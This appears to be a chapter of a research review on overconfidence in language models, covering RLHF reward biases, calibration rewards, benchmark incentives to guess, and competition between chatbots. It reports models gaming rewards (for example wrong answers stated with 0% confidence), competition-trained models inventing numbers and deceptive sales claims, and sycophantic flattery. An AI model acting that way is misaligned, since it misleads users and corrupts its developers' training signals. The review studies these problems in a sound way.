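Models may learn confident wording from the text they are trained on. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, describe an earlier proposal that models pick up poor habits of expressing certainty from both online question-and-answer forums and people's preferences. Their own results suggest that models follow the customs of each language. When GPT-4o answered in Japanese, 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Speakers of the two languages differ in the same direction. However, each prompt included sample expressions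 from speakers of the language, so some of the difference may come from the model copying those samples.

GPT-4o was overconfident in all five languages that Rathi and colleagues studied. About 15% of the answers it worded as nearly certain were wrong.

Another possibility is that training toward any reward encourages overconfidence, whoever sets the reward. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* summarizes work by Xie and colleagues, who find that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while models trained to maximize a reward learn to exploit it by overstating their confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* similarly suggests that the later stages of training may strengthen overconfidence that is already there. It tested only models that had been through those stages, so it could not determine when the overconfidence began. Comparing the same model after pretraining,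 after fine-tuning and after RLHF would answer that question.

Developers sometimes penalize hedging on purpose. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, an automated judge compares the claims in each description. Putting "possibly" in front of everything could shield a model from penalties for wrong claims, so the method allows a certain number of hedges and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each additional one. Five extra hedges cut the reward by about 39%. The rule has a sensible purpose, but it counts words without checking whether the model had reason to be unsure. A model can learn to avoid hedging this way even if human raters don't dislike it.

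### Corrections and their side effects

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the reward. In the first, they trained the reward model to give higher scores to preferred answers with high confidence and to rejected answers with low confidence. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what remains, and then adds

2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5),

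with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains a point if the model stated full confidence, and an answer one point below average loses a point.

Calibration error was lower than with ordinary RLHF in 47 of 48 comparisons, but some of the remaining errors were very large. When the corrected Llama models answered math problems without step-by-step reasoning, they got only 10 to 12% right, and their calibration error was still more than 80 points.

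The corrected models' confidence scores also remained poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A useful score should be higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one much more than half the time. For the corrected models, it was higher 49% to 70% of the time, depending on the test. The correction mostly lowered their confidence overall, like an advisor who learns to say 75% about everything instead of 95%. A version for DPO did better, raising the figure from 53% to 72% on math problems with step-by-step reasoning.

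The second correction also isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. Stating 60% confidence gives an expected bonus of 0.04, while stating 100% gives 0.20. A model that fully maximized this reward would always state either 100% or 0% confidence. An answer that scores above average may also be false, if raters liked it for other reasons.

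Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal calculations. They record the model's activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and average the difference to find a direction that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from the activity before the model computes its score. Removing it reduced the penalty on hedging in all five reward models and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%.

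They used the same technique on stated levels of confidence (low, medium or high), but it was harder to get right. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level a reward model scored highest and whether it picked the correct answer, so higher is better. Strength is how much of the direction they removed.

| Reward model | No change | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
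| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

At full strength, the edit doubled the correlation for the first model but cut it by more than half for the other two. In those two, it probably removed useful information along with the bias. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to find the right strength for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so they can't say whether its answers would have been better calibrated.

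Reward models often favor long answers, so developers may add a penalty for length. In later work with Lamparth, the same researchers applied such a penalty to the model whose confidence had not changed under ordinary RLHF, subtracting up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct.

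Hedges make answers longer, which may explain part of the change. At the highest penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers an answer's score by 0.8 points, and the reward model may lower it further because the answer hedges. The shorter answers may also have left out reasoning the model needed to answer correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

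Lamparth and colleagues prove that if developers test a corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers, they cannot determine from any score whether the correction removed a bias or moved it somewhere else. They also have to examine what a language model writes after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that the reported evidence was never enough to rule out a new bias.

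### Rewarding calibration directly

When a question has a known answer, developers can score a model's stated confidence with a proper scoring rule instead of a reward model. The Brier score isn't enough on its own, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of exploit confidence reward hacking and finds that it can happen with practical datasets.

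Adding a fixed reward for being correct solves the problem. Suppose the model earns one point for a correct answer, minus its Brier score. If its answer has a chance p of being correct and it states p, it expects

p − p(1 − p) = p².

An answer with a 70% chance of being correct is then worth 0.49 on average, and a deliberately wrong one is worth nothing. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* also proves that a reward can work if it lets the model abstain. Abstaining earns nothing, a correct answer earns a fixed amount, and a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on how sure the model should be before it answers.

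*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained two small models with a reward based on the Brier score. After training, their calibration errors were 0.133 and 0.039, even though they answered only 27% and 21% of the test questions correctly. The models had evidently learned to state low confidence on questions they usually got wrong. But each used only seven or eight different confidence values, so their estimates were fairly coarse.

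Models that are already overconfident can be slow to learn from such a reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models trained to reason at length start with stated confidence bunched in a narrow range. If a model almost never outputs a confidence of 40%, training has few chances to reward it for doing so. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model on a wider range of confidence levels, derived from its own sampled answers, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

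All of these rewards require a known correct answer. A developer can check an answer to a math problem or a trivia question, but not advice about whether someone should change careers or a forecast of how a new product will sell in five years. For questions like these, developers still depend on what people think of the answer when they read it.

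## Competition between AI systems for users and benchmark scores

A developer that trains a chatbot on people's approval has some reason to favor confident wording even without competitors. Several companies sell similar chatbots, and users can switch between them within minutes. This competition could strengthen the incentive to sound confident, as it did for the human advisors who became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers. It could also weaken that incentive if users leave chatbots that mislead them.

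### Models trained to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles, and were told to stay faithful to the source. Each model wrote two versions of every message. Another language model simulated 20 customers, voters or readers, each with a short biography, and chose between the versions. El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred.

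They then compared each trained model with its untrained original on new products, candidates and articles, 1,024 of each. They used GPT-4o to check the sales pitches for deceptive practices, and the speeches and posts for numbers that did not appear in the source. The table shows how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, and how common these false claims were before and after training.

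| Task and model | Gain in wins | False claims before | False claims after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.41 points | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.16 points | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.44 points | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.82 points | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |

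In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen. When both figures come from the same model, the link between winning and misleading is weaker, especially in sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, but its sales barely increased. That rise was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could be chance. Llama won many more customers with hardly any more misrepresentation.

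The clearest harm is in Qwen's social media posts. The share of these posts with invented numbers rose further, to 4.79%, under a second training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. Llama's share fell under both methods, to 5.53% under the second.

El and Zou also tested whether real people preferred the trained model's pitches. They showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, with one pitch from Llama before training and the other from Llama after the second kind of training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The evidence is a bit weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because El and Zou treated the choices as independent even though each person made about 25 of them.

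False claims probably explain little of this preference. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, or about one or two of the 49. Even if every flagged pitch had won all its comparisons instead of half, the model's share of wins would have risen by only 1.3 points. Vague praise may have contributed more. One trained model wrote that a watch case was "made from high-quality materials", although its untrained version made no claim about the material. El and Zou call such phrases a gray area because they can mislead a customer without being demonstrably false.

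The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, training produced at least as many extra choices on average as before. Misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18% on average, but invented numbers in campaign speeches did not become more common. Qwen's sales gain was 4 points instead of almost zero, while its misrepresentation rose by only 9%.

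This study measures false claims, not calibration. In one social media post, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave a toll of at least 78. Replacing a lower bound with an exact figure resembles overprecision. But GPT-4o was instructed to flag any number missing from the source, so an invented number would count as a false claim even if the post called it a rough guess. A model could also express much more confidence in its true claims without affecting the results.

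### Whether rivalry adds to approval

El and Zou describe their setting as market competition, but during training each message competed only with another message from the same model. Training a model on the message an audience prefers is a form of training on approval, much like RLHF. No model in the study was trained without a competing message, so the results can't show whether rivalry made the models' behavior worse. To test this, researchers could train a second group of models by showing customers a single pitch and asking whether they would buy the product. If those models made fewer false claims, that would suggest rivalry adds to the problem.

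Competition could give AI developers a reason to pursue even a small advantage from confident wording. Suppose two equally good chatbots compete on a public leaderboard, where visitors see an answer from each and vote for the better one. If confident wording wins 52% of the votes, it gives a chatbot a lead of about 14 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. A developer trailing by 10 points could take first place just by making its chatbot sound surer. Its rival would then have a reason to do the same, as competing human advisors do.

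### How much flattery users want

Researchers have studied users' taste for flattery more directly. Flattery differs from overconfidence, since a chatbot can hesitantly tell a user that he was right to quit his job, or tell him with complete certainty that he was wrong. But if users return to chatbots that tell them what they want to hear, companies have a commercial reason to give bad advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behavior as justified or with one that treated it as unjustified.

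People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also became more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because flattery encourages people to use the product.

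However, the experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one that condemned the user's behavior, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer flattery to balanced advice. Participants also reported only whether they intended to come back, and nobody checked whether they did.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether users want more flattery than they already get. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions on subjects such as investing, charitable giving and stock-market forecasts. Participants talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, and before others to one that was also told to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning." About 62% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the chatbot with the extra instruction.

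Users slightly preferred the less flattering chatbot. On a five-point scale, they rated the more flattering one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again for a later decision, though that difference could have been chance. These differences are tiny, but if users wanted more flattery, the more flattering chatbot should have scored higher.

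The two studies' results are compatible, because users may want some agreement but not unlimited agreement. The subject may matter too. Someone describing a fight with a friend has more reason to want reassurance than someone deciding how to invest.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also shows that a chatbot can make users overconfident by flattering them, even without stating high confidence itself. On questions with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate and more certain. The more flattering one increased their certainty more but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

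### How much flattery companies supply

Conlon and Schwardmann found little evidence that newer models flatter users more than older ones, which we would expect if rivalry were pushing companies toward more and more flattery. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the points for and against the user's leaning in each reply. Every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones, but the supporting share had risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise could have been chance (p = 0.136). At that rate, models would need about ten years to become as one-sided as the deliberately flattering chatbot.

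This is evidence against a continuing race to flatter users, but competition could still have caused the current level of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount users like best and stopped there. They did not measure how confident the models sounded, so the trend in confident wording could be different.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers also compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to guess, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

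"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. On a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers, these guesses would have scored no worse than declining to answer.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets four right. The table shows their scores with no penalty for wrong answers and with three points off for each one.

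| Model | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 64 | −44 |

Without a penalty, the guesser ranks first despite giving 36 wrong answers. The penalty reverses the ranking.

An evaluator can choose the penalty to match how sure a model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right then expects

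p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score is 4p − 3. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 and should say "I don't know". An overconfident model pays for its mistake. If it believes it is 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time, it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average.

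This rule rewards a model for judging correctly when to answer, but not for stating its confidence accurately. A model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure will both answer, so the evaluator can't tell which is more confident. To find out, the evaluator would have to ask each model for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule. Even then, ranking the models could bring back the incentives of a forecasting contest.

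Ordinary grading doesn't directly reward confident wording. If a grader checks only the answer, "September 30, but I'm only guessing" earns as much as "September 30". But a benchmark may reward unjustified precision. Kalai and colleagues point out that a bluffing model gives an exact date instead of "sometime in autumn". If the grader accepts only the exact date, the honest range scores zero.

False answers have causes besides competition on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can make errors after its initial training even if the training text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They give benchmarks as a reason why further training doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance.

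Kalai and colleagues doubt that new tests for false answers will solve the problem, because a developer that trains its model to admit ignorance may do well on those tests but fall behind on better-known ones. They want evaluators to change how the main benchmarks score uncertain answers. They cite the 2025 AI Index, a yearly report on the field, which found that tests for false answers had not become widely used. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly asserts that most evaluations grade answers only as right or wrong.

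### Training that pays for calibration

Developers can change the reward in their own training without waiting for evaluators. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. One version earned a point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The other also stated its confidence, and the researchers subtracted its Brier score from that reward.

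| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model that earned points only for correct answers seems to have become almost certain of everything. On questions like those in its training, it was wrong 37% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, the same error it would have if it always stated 100% confidence. On the other tasks, it was wrong 46% of the time, and its calibration error again matched its error rate. By the same reasoning, the untrained model was about 93% confident on average. So a model's stated confidence can rise without any human approval.

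The reward for calibration nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also made stated confidence more informative: the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model that earned points only for correct answers. On unfamiliar tasks the calibration error was still 0.21, so users would need to treat the stated confidence with caution.

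Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score works in this reward but the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, does not. Suppose a model is 50% sure of its best answer and states that confidence. With the logarithmic score, its expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 for uncertainty, or −0.19. It could get zero, a higher reward, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the penalty for uncertainty is only 0.25, so the best answer has an expected reward of 0.25 and still beats the wrong one.

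A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second program to estimate whether its answers are right. The best one Damani and colleagues tried had a calibration error of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on other tasks, almost as good as the special reward. But it required running two large models instead of one.

On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, the calibrated model would score 62.1% on the familiar questions, slightly below its rival's 63.0%. A developer would therefore lose little by training for calibration, but the improvement in calibration would not count toward the score.

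### Customers who pay for errors

Competition could favor calibrated models if customers choose the AI that helps them make the best decisions. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility mathematically. In its model, each company has its own aims and decides in advance how its AI will respond, and each user then picks the AI that serves her best. Suppose two drug makers offer AI systems to doctors. If one system always recommends its maker's drug, the other company can attract a doctor with a system that honestly tells her which drug suits each patient, and that company will still sell its own drug to the patients it suits.

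Collina and colleagues find that competition can protect users even when no company shares their interests. This works if companies can tailor their AI to each user and each user's interests roughly match some weighted mix of the companies' aims. Users then do nearly as well as they would with an AI that served only them and knew what all the companies know in common. But if each company must offer everyone the same AI, the companies may settle on systems that reveal almost nothing useful.

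The result depends on users knowing which AI helps them most. Collina and colleagues assume that people can learn this by trying different systems. The buyers in the weight-guessing experiment could not easily do this and relied on confidence instead.

More competition may not help users, even when they choose the system they like best. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two platforms serving two equally large groups of users. With two models available, each platform offers a different one, and users' average satisfaction is 0.85. When a third becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and satisfaction falls to 0.84. Satisfaction here means how much users like the output, so platforms would gain by offering unjustified certainty if users liked it.

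Customers who are harmed by errors have more reason to check accuracy. Suppose a correct answer saves a company $1 and a wrong one costs it $3, while "I don't know" costs nothing because an employee takes over. The company should judge models by the same rule as an evaluator who takes off three points for a wrong answer. On the 100 questions in the earlier example, the model that admits ignorance would save the company $60, while the model that always guesses would cost it $44. The company can find this out before buying by testing both models on old cases with known outcomes. A person asking about chest pain, however, has only one case and may never learn whether the answer was right.

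Ordinary users seem to value usefulness. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help with complex questions and with questions that had correct answers. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by about 5 percentage points, a larger effect than extra flattery had. But they rated the advice right after each decision, so they were judging how useful it seemed, not how it turned out.

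An AI's errors may also harm someone other than the customer who pays for it. El and Zou note that the public is usually the one harmed by deceptive advertising and disinformation, unless a court holds the company liable. A shop that uses an AI to write its sales pitches may check whether they sell, but it has less reason to check a claim that a watch case is silicone if few buyers will return the case.
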